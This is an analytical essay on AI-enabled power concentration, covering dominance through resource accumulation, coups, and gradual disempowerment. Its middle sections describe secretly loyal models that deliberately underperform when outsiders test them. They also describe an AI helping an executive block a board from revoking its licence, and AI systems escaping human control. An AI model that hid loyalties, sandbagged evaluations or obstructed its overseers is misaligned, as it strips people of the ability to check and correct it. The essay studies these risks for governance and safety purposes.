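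Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others will copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or learn from whatever the leader publishes. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build when it announced its o1 reasoning model and included a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its outputs.

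Davidson expects copying to be widespread by default, because AI is most valuable when combined with resources that are spread around the world. Suppose German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build robots in existing German factories. The AI companies earn money, but the robots and the factories that will build the next generation are in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the profit. Stopping such deals would require banning American companies from making some of their most valuable sales.

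A majority bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would deter a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

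He concludes that the leading country (the United States or China) probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that a bloc of the United States and its allies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make such an effort.

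### Making a temporary lead permanent

Davidson's other argument is that a country could become dominant by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology made the rest usable, and materials did not run short, output could rise by a factor of about a billion, or roughly 30 more doublings. A country that claimed all of the solar system's unclaimed resources would control more than 99.9% of everything within reach.

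A country with 60% of the world's output would not obviously be able to take more than 60% of these resources, especially if others saw what was coming. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But even a proportional division would address the weakness in the growth model, which is that a country with 90% of output would normally lose its lead once its technology reached its limits and others caught up. If that country took 90% of the solar system's resources first, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

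Something similar could happen on a smaller scale long before anyone mines asteroids. A developer could use a brief technical lead to acquire patents, long-term chip contracts and land with a good power supply. It would still have these when its AI was no longer the best, so it could keep an advantage.

### Whether one company could do it

An appendix to Forethought's analysis covers the same question for a single company, a case closer to that of the developer deciding on a licence. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. By then, AI would do nearly all the world's cognitive work, so the company would control nearly all of it.

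A company with a lead in AI would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not buy half of it. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its stock doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. If the stock takes a year to double, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion in that time.

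Davidson first guessed that the doubling time would be about a year just after AI could do all human work, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later added that the relevant moment was the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI to design its machines. That made success seem more plausible to him, but he still thought it unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

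A company does have one advantage over a country, which is that it can more easily keep its technology from spreading. Competing American firms spread technology because each profits from its own sales, even if the country's lead shrinks. A single company would lose its own lead by selling, and it can refuse to sell. It could protect its technology even more easily if obedient AIs did most of the work, since fewer employees could leak a design or take it to a competitor.

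### Why the decision to accumulate matters

Davidson points out that a country trying to get as rich as possible needs different policies from one trying to outgrow everyone else. Selling AI to German factories makes American companies and the world richer, but it lowers America's share of future output. A country that wanted the largest share would turn down some profitable sales.

Whether an AI that is allowed to accumulate resources becomes dominant depends partly on what its developer tells it to do. If the developer tells it to earn as much as it can, the AI will sell advanced services widely, and its customers and rivals will learn from them. If the developer tells it to stay ahead of every possible rival, the AI has a reason to withhold its best technology, buy up scarce inputs and prefer deals that leave others dependent. The developer's accounts might look much the same in the first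 year under either instruction, but the second directs the AI to make the concerted effort that Davidson thinks is needed to outgrow others.

A lead is therefore dangerous mainly when the leader also has a policy of extending it. A leader that showed restraint would stay the same number of months ahead, and when progress is fast its AI might be far better than anyone else's, but most of the new factories and income would go to other people. However, the defensive reason for a licence, keeping any rogue AI from catching up, calls for the more exclusive instruction, because an AI cannot easily deny technology to rogue AIs while sharing it with every company whose AI might go rogue.

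### The dispute over catching up

Readers challenged Davidson's analysis from both directions. One commenter thought he had greatly overestimated copying, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI let the leading country develop technology 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The commenter argued that spying would also get harder, because AIs in a data centre would hold the secrets that human employees now carry in their heads.

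Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. This reply depends on the followers having good AI too. The commenter was imagining followers with much weaker AI, or none, and the two agreed that much of their disagreement was about the size of this gap. Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times faster. German companies using AI six months behind the leader's could plausibly fail to keep up, though they might do much better if they could buy access to the leader's AI.

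The commenter went further and argued that a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. At 100 times the normal speed of progress, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead in military technology. The commenter's example was Israel with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's AI computing power. Partway through, the commenter dropped this version because the United States has more than ten times as much computing power and would catch up quickly. The revised example assumes that the United States would need six more months. The correction shows that a lead in time helps a country little if its rival can run far more AI researchers.

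The same commenter thought a company could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell drugs, software and films, spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour, and use those to build a robot economy for its own use. Once that economy was large enough, it would no longer need income from anyone else.

Davidson objected that the company would need firms such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which could demand a large share of the gains or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Foreign governments could also tax whatever the company built on their soil. The commenter answered that a clever enough AI could buy ASML, steal its data, poach its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers' parts would still take many months, because its factories represent years of those suppliers' output.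 He thought the commenter's best point was that a company able to sabotage its rivals for years could take away ASML's option of waiting. After a rough simulation, he still bet against the company, but with less confidence.

Whether a small lead grows into dominance depends largely on timing that nobody can yet measure. If AI research speeds up enormously and then levels off years before robots can build robots quickly, followers will get equally good AI while others still own most factories. If research is still speeding up when robots can build robots quickly, the leader could own more than half of the useful machinery before anyone catches up.

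A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that economic size would be enough for dominance. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Others replied that a country with a sufficiently advanced economy might learn to disable those weapons or move its industry into space. Until then, even a country that produced nearly everything in the world could lack a decisive strategic advantage over a poor state with a few dozen warheads.

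### How fast progress was speeding up in 2026

The best measurement of whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

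The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

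A doubled pace of progress makes a lead in time more valuable, but only moderately so far. If, for illustration, capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a six-month lead that used to give a 1.4-fold advantage in capability now gives a twofold one. The same lead would give a 64-fold advantage if capability doubled every month, but that would require another sixfold increase in speed.

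Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Her reasoning starts from effective compute, AI developers' term for training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If computing and efficiency each normally supply half of the growth, and computing grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

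Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of the increase in speed, so progressing two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much. She compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own gain at about twelvefold.

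The calculation supports both sides of the argument about $\phi$. AI's contribution is already large enough to show up in overall progress, so the feedback loop exists. But a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' work only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments need computing and ideas are getting harder to find. AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain that doubled pace. We can't tell from one measured increase in speed whether the next will be larger or smaller.

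Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the acceleration to continue and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI improves itself in a continuing loop, less than a year away. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check this finding. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

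Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This is a small example of a leader limiting the spread of technology, and it has an ordinary commercial explanation. It also makes Anthropic's lead harder for outsiders to see. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by the old rate of progress, and the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, found it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

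### How large the leads are now

The gaps between leading American companies seem short. In the 2025 discussion of Davidson's analysis, one participant estimated from recent trends that the leader was about three months ahead. A three-month lead is a factor of 1.2 with doubling every year, or 1.4 with doubling every six months. Even with doubling every month, it would be only a factor of 8, compared with 64 for a six-month lead. Because companies keep their best models private, the true gap could be longer or shorter.

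Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If that continued, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's each year. One company could therefore gain a commanding position even if growth is only exponential, because exponential growth preserves relative sizes only when the rates are equal. Revenue also pays for computing power that helps build the next model. But tenfold growth cannot last many years, because the company's revenue would approach the size of the whole economy.

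The computing gap between the United States and China is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined that with Huawei's chip sales. By their estimate, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

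Comparisons of single sites are weak evidence about national totals, but chip production supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up because of export controls.

Chinese companies have partly made up the difference by renting. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing that China uses remotely at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site. Rented computing is a form of the diffusion that Davidson describes, because the owners profit while their country's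 lead shrinks. It is also easier to take back than copied technology, because the owner can end the rental.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on China's AI industry, describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. Parekh puts the American lead at the frontier at nine months, up from between three and six. A nine-month lead is a factor of 1.7 with yearly doubling, 2.8 with doubling every six months and 512 with monthly doubling.

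These measures resemble the coordinated effort that Davidson thought a leading country would need, but their stated target is China, and most of the world can still buy American AI. They also don't slow copying among American companies. To pull away from its domestic rivals, a developer would itself have to keep its technology from them, and it would need far more computing power than a three-month lead provides.

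## How an obedient AI's gains become its controllers' power

Suppose the developer grants the licence and the plan works. A few years later, its AI has earned a fortune, filled data centres with chips and bought factories that make more machines. The developer's managers are very rich, but they can't yet overrule a court or stay in charge after the public turns against them. Doing either has always required other people's cooperation, and an obedient AI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

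### The people who could refuse

A dictator needs soldiers to arrest people who object, officials to keep records, and enough other people working to pay for it all. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the argument that this dependence on others always keeps some power spread through society.

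Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might report the plot. But coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Civilian projects also depend on their workers' consent. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable.

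*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this dependence. People influence economies and states deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because economies and states need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if it does not care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

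Regimes' need for people has never reliably protected those people from cruelty. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, ideologies have driven people to commit murder and genocide. But regimes that relied on human labour eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and a regime that relied on machines might survive that failure.

Hadshar notes that the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and that factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. But the new holders of power still needed large numbers of people. A mill owner who replaced the weavers still depended on mechanics, clerks and police. AI that could do nearly all kinds of work might replace all of these people at once. If it were also corrigible, its principal could retrain any copy that refused an order, which is harder to do with a human officer.

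### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought identifies three risk factors that could make coups more likely, even in stable democracies. The most direct is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Forethought roughly estimates that one company could run 1 to 10 billion AI copies by 2030 if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would match 5 to 50 billion human workers.

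Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to obey their leaders slavishly by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. But they describe three ways in which excessive loyalty could still develop:

- A leading AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity.
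- During a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- A popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch, with orders to give priority to presidential directives and only minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign in protest, and the president carries on without them.

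In the third case, AI can make mass resignation, an old form of resistance, help the president it is meant to oppose. A government that relies on human officials has trouble functioning when many of them resign, but a president who already wants to replace them with AI may welcome their departure.

Good intentions would not entirely solve this, because it is hard to specify what an AI should do. Heads of state and chief executives have real authority, and an AI that constantly second-guessed them would be of little use. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal. An AI may also lack the context to recognise that an order is part of a coup.

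Letting an AI accumulate resources makes this risk factor worse because more work is done on one principal's instructions. Without that permission, most copies of the developer's AI work for customers, who set the tasks and notice if the results are against their interests, but with it, many more copies work for the developer itself. The AI may also buy companies such as a chip plant or a power company. Even if nobody is planning a coup, it has a business reason to replace their managers and staff with AI if that speeds up accumulation, and each replacement removes someone who could have refused a later order.

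A company that replaced its accountants and engineers with obedient AI would still have no soldiers. A loyal AI workforce can seize a state directly only if some of it controls weapons, so permission to accumulate resources is more dangerous in this respect when a government grants it to an AI that also serves the armed forces.

### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI, to serve a particular person or group. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to work for an institution while serving someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source, though officials, senior employees or foreign governments might also be responsible.

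A chief executive could replace staff with openly obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would help build later ones and pass the loyalty on. An army might eventually buy one of their descendants. Its testers would be looking for a hidden loyalty introduced several generations earlier by systems that could put great effort into getting it past the tests.

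When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Adding such deception to a prominent model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. As AI does more of this work, a plotter has to recruit or deceive fewer people. Detection should also improve, but Forethought leaves open whether it will keep up. Even with good methods, auditors might fail if the company has much better AI than they do or refuses them access to the model's internals and training data.

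An AI can be perfectly aligned with the person it secretly serves and correct its mistakes whenever that person asks. Suppose a board of directors licenses an AI to accumulate resources, and one executive has secretly made the AI loyal to him. The board sees the earnings and the data centres and believes it can stop the programme at any time. If the directors try to revoke the licence, the AI may help the executive stop them, leaving them unable to use that right when they most need it.

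Letting an AI accumulate resources makes a secret loyalty more valuable, because whoever the AI really serves gains the use of everything it gathers. It also helps the loyalty spread, since an AI told to acquire influence will look for government contracts and stakes in important suppliers, which could put its copies inside other institutions. The threat of rogue AI also gives the developer a respectable reason to keep its training methods secret, which makes auditing harder.

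### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

AI could help someone seize power even if no army or ministry had automated its work. Forethought's remaining risk factor is that a few people could have AI much better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check.

Forethought expects fewer AI projects, and fewer people within each project, to have access to the best models. Rising costs will push some developers out. The first to automate its research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security. Within a project, managers have good reason to restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Researchers now need access to the best models to do their work, but if AI takes over that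 work, they lose the access along with their jobs.

A small group could then hide how capable its AI had become. As of April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it.

A group with exclusive access to an obedient AI could develop weapons without employing scientists who might expose the project. It might break into military systems that the state had automated. It could also use the AI to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

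Permission to accumulate resources affects this risk factor more directly than any other. An AI ordered to acquire computing power and influence might buy up chips and lobby for restrictions on competitors as part of its ordinary work. Sabotaging competitors would be a further step, but a developer could come to see sabotage as defence if it believed a rival was about to lose control of a model. Withholding technology for defensive reasons also tends to leave the strongest systems with a few people.

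### How a coup could follow

The risk factors reinforce one another. Forethought illustrates this with an invented official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. Later he worries that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. An AI adviser that nobody else can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce does so. No outside organisation has good enough AI to find the hidden loyalty, so the army deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

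Reeves seems to start out afraid of what others will do with his technology. The developer considering a licence has a similar fear, and may sincerely believe he is preventing a disaster. His orders would be the same if he were acting from ambition, so an obedient AI has no need to tell the two motives apart.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could use systems built to obey one person, a developer could use systems with a secret loyalty, or a group with superior hacking abilities could take over someone else's systems. These three routes require a state to have already widely deployed autonomous weapons. The fourth is to build a new force quickly and secretly, which requires factories and materials but no prior automation of the army. An AI allowed to accumulate resources could supply those factories and materials, so that permission matters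 most for the fourth route.

A coup leader normally has to keep rewarding supporters, who could otherwise remove him. With enough loyal AI, he could replace even his closest allies. Forethought thinks such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue his goals far into the future.

Someone who seized control of one state would still not control the world. Hadshar stresses in her profile that no single institution, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. A successful coup could bring its leader much closer to making them, particularly in the country that led in AI, but the leader would still have to deal with other countries that had their own armies and economies.

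### Dominance without a coup

A small group might come to make most important decisions without breaking into anything or using force. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes two ways this could happen. Some people might become so rich that they could influence institutions easily or bypass them, and most other people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together. She reports that experts disagree about how important these processes are compared with a deliberate seizure of power.

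People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of American output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the money now paid to workers goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to those that don't. Minimum wages and social security contributions give employers another reason to switch, since AI has few comparable costs.

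Democratic governments promise to serve their citizens, and they also have a financial reason to do so, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. Automation would weaken that reason. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of income going to workers falls from 60% to 10%, and one company receives half of the rest. The company would then supply 45% of the government's revenue, four and a half times as much as all the workers. A minister might still care about voters, but would find it hard to ignore a warning that the company planned to invest elsewhere.

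An AI licensed to accumulate resources could produce this result entirely through legal purchases and sales. It is not a crime to earn half of a country's profits, and the AI would not have to do anything its principal needed to hide. Competition law might limit particular mergers, but a company can also grow by building new businesses. Growth on this scale would go far beyond past experience. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

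People might also come to depend on the group in daily life. Those without useful work would need income from shares, government payments or the companies themselves. They could still be much richer than people are today. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for this situation, in which living standards hold up or improve while people lose their influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford. In both cases, the public could no longer apply pressure by striking, because employers would not need human workers.

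Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines politicians competing to offer voters the best material benefits, which voters happily accept because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Even without such a group, rapid change would make elections less useful, because much could become irreversible between votes.

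People must understand an arrangement before they can vote against it. Hadshar worries that fast progress and competition could leave the public confused, and that people seeking power could deliberately add to the confusion. They could do this through the AI systems that people consult for news and advice, especially if a few companies made most of those systems.

Her profile includes an invented example. Apex AI, an American company, automates AI research in 2029, a few months before its competitors. Fearing China, the government places all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60% of the computing power used for American AI, but the council's economic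 models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the companies' executives could openly take control, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft and evaluate most of the council's proposals.

In the Apex story, the company's AI subtly favours it in ways that less advanced models cannot detect, so the company's dominance is not purely lawful. Without that hidden bias, the president might have received honest forecasts and blocked the merger. But even honest advisers would have had to mention the company's real importance to the budget and to competition with China. The legal route to dominance is therefore still possible, but slower and less certain than the story suggests.

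Hadshar also lists forces that would spread power. If AI companies compete hard, consumers will get steadily better models, which could narrow differences in ability between people. AI could make governments more transparent and help citizens express their preferences directly. An intelligence explosion might never happen, or might stall and let others catch up. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose to a rival. A licence to accumulate resources weakens competition between AI companies if the AI uses its resources to buy competitors or withhold its best models. It has less effect on the other forces.

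Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that the owners may not hold the power either. AI may make economic decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, so control could pass gradually from people to AI without a rebellion. An owner with a corrigible AI could still stop it or change its instructions, but he might have little idea what would happen if he did. He could have a great deal of power over other people and only a poor understanding of how he was using it.

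### Relying on a company for protection from its own AI

The strongest reason for granting a licence is defence, but successful defence makes people dependent on the AI that protects them. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra observes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars (Cotra, 2026). People will likewise increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find and fix software weaknesses because AI can discover so many. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere.

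This is tolerable while several companies have equally good AI, because a government that distrusts one company's system can use another's to check it. The leading American companies are only months apart, but Cotra warns that an intelligence explosion could make even that gap enormous. Human institutions and every other AI might then be unable to defend against the leader's AI. If that AI were Anthropic's Claude, to use Cotra's example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude itself for protection against it.

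The police and the army would then depend on one company that the government could not check. Cotra writes that if the company's AI put the chief executive's orders above the government's, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the state. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

States have long bought weapons from private firms without handing those firms control. A state can usually inspect what it buys, find a second supplier or, as a last resort, send soldiers to the factory. Cotra's argument applies when the state needs the company's product to do the inspecting and its soldiers' equipment runs on that product too. The argument depends on one company being far ahead of everyone else, and so far in 2026 none of the leading American companies has such a lead over the others.

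The licensed developer's success would create this dependence, because the better its AI protected everyone from rogue systems, the more dangerous it would be to switch it off. Customers and governments could distrust the developer's managers and still ask them to keep the AI running. The managers could then bargain over taxes, regulation or the terms of the licence without making a threat, because everyone would know the danger of losing the protection.

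Having several companies at the same level would avoid the problem, but Cotra notes that this would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers rules about access and obedience to the law, with outside verification. Linch, a commenter on her essay, thought it much more likely that the executive branch would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and gain a great deal of control over how developers train and release their models. That would end the state's dependence on a private company and might put the same systems under a president's command.

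### Whether a company or a government would hold the power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) presents the most far-reaching version of this argument, which concerns the whole world. It considers what happens after some project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Its author describes it as unfinished and does not plan to continue that line of research, but the argument is clear enough to examine in steps.

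1. Developers learn how to align AI, so the project that builds AGI must decide what to align it to.
2. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the AI's written rules are unclear or someone wants to change them. The board then controls the AI and its successors.
3. A large intelligence explosion quickly produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.
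4. Unless others act quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence or claim the resources of space.
5. For a time, the project determines what happens to the world. It may give power back, but only if it chooses to.

At that point nobody can overrule the project, so it has become a *de facto* world government, even though no treaty created it. Forethought calls the list of abilities in the fourth step speculative. How far a project gets depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement continues and how much the project relies on outsiders. The author thinks the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion, but that it also allows for far less dramatic outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow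 progress and competitors soon catch up.

Letting an AI accumulate resources would affect the last of those conditions most. If a project has to rent its data centres and buy its chips, a supplier can stop it by refusing to do business. The project needs fewer people's agreement once its AI has spent several years buying power stations, chip plants and robot factories.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. Its home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to once it is clearly becoming very powerful. Police can also find the company's data centers, which are large and need permits, power lines and cooling. A government project has no such authority above it. Foreign countries could try to restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, and might demand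 a copy of the AI in return for backing down. These threats would have less effect on an alliance that had greater military strength and contained the whole chip supply chain.

The company's disadvantage depends on the government acting in time. The government must first see what is happening, and a company that keeps its best models internal can look weaker than it is. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a mild warning, since the acceleration was clear only when unreleased models were included. The government must also be able to act, and Cotra explains how it could lose that ability by coming to rely on the company's AI for its own defence. The government would still be stronger when it confronted a company that had grown slowly and openly, but it might not be if the company had grown very quickly.

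If a company did succeed, its internal checks would probably be weak. Forethought points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. By default, the AI would answer to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. Even if it answered to the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. A board that kept control would still answer mainly to large shareholders, who make up a small part of society.

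Democratic governments have elections, courts and legislatures, and a better claim to political power than companies. But those checks also depend on people, many of whom a head of government could replace with AI. A democratic state is therefore a safer holder of a licence than a company only while its institutions can still restrain its leader. An autocrat starts with fewer restraints, so he would face less resistance in using a licence to gain lasting control. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, in which other members could resist if one government became authoritarian.

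Forethought also expects the relevant government to intervene if a private company reaches AGI first. Officials would then set up a government project in haste, without other countries. The company's accumulated computing power, factories and obedient AI workers could pass to the state in a single step. Even if the company's managers were honest and public-spirited, they might spend years building up resources that someone else would control.

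### How likely each route is

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus gives a probability for each of the main routes. The overall estimate is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

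Most of that risk involves heads of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government partners with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus puts this share lower because the company's own government could notice the threat and step in, which is much the same reason Forethought's note on world government gives.

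These figures are uncertain because they mix the author's gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about more detailed questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose a forgotten obstacle or an inconsistency, but it adds no data, and errors in the parts can multiply. The ranges are wide, as nonplus acknowledges, and there is no record of earlier superintelligences to check the numbers against. The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the percentages because readers can examine the reason behind it.

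The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance, and solved alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, would put the probability of this outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. That figure leaves out futures where alignment fails. The other 77% of the original estimate also includes futures in which power is not widely shared, because a ruling group of 30 people, or of several hundred, would fall outside the definition but could still dominate everyone else.

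Others see more danger from companies. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could in effect become the world's dictator. Neither scenario in the group's earlier *AI 2027* ended that way. In one, misaligned AI escaped human control. In the other, the government partly nationalised AI in time, leaving the chief executive as one of several members of an oversight committee, whose extreme power the group also considered undesirable. The main weakness in the case for a low estimate of the risk from companies is its assumption that the government would notice a takeover, since a chief executive might act quietly.

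The 8% figure also understates how much companies matter, because it excludes one of the two largest routes, a partnership between a head of government and an AI company. The government would supply legal authority and force, and the company would supply the AI. Neither would have to defeat the other, and the government's ability to stop the company would no longer protect anyone else.

nonplus's summary gives no separate estimate for a world in which developers let their AI accumulate resources, so the figures cannot show how much a licence would add to the risk. The direction is easier to judge. A licence would give a company more with which to resist its government, but it would also make the company a more valuable ally or a more tempting target for seizure. If governments are as hard to get past as nonplus believes, much of the added danger from a private company's licence would come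 from the president or prime minister who ended up controlling what the company had built.

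## Comparing human misuse with a rogue AI takeover

If the argument from competition is right, letting aligned AI accumulate resources makes a rogue AI takeover less likely and rule by a few people more likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each probability changes and how bad each outcome would be.
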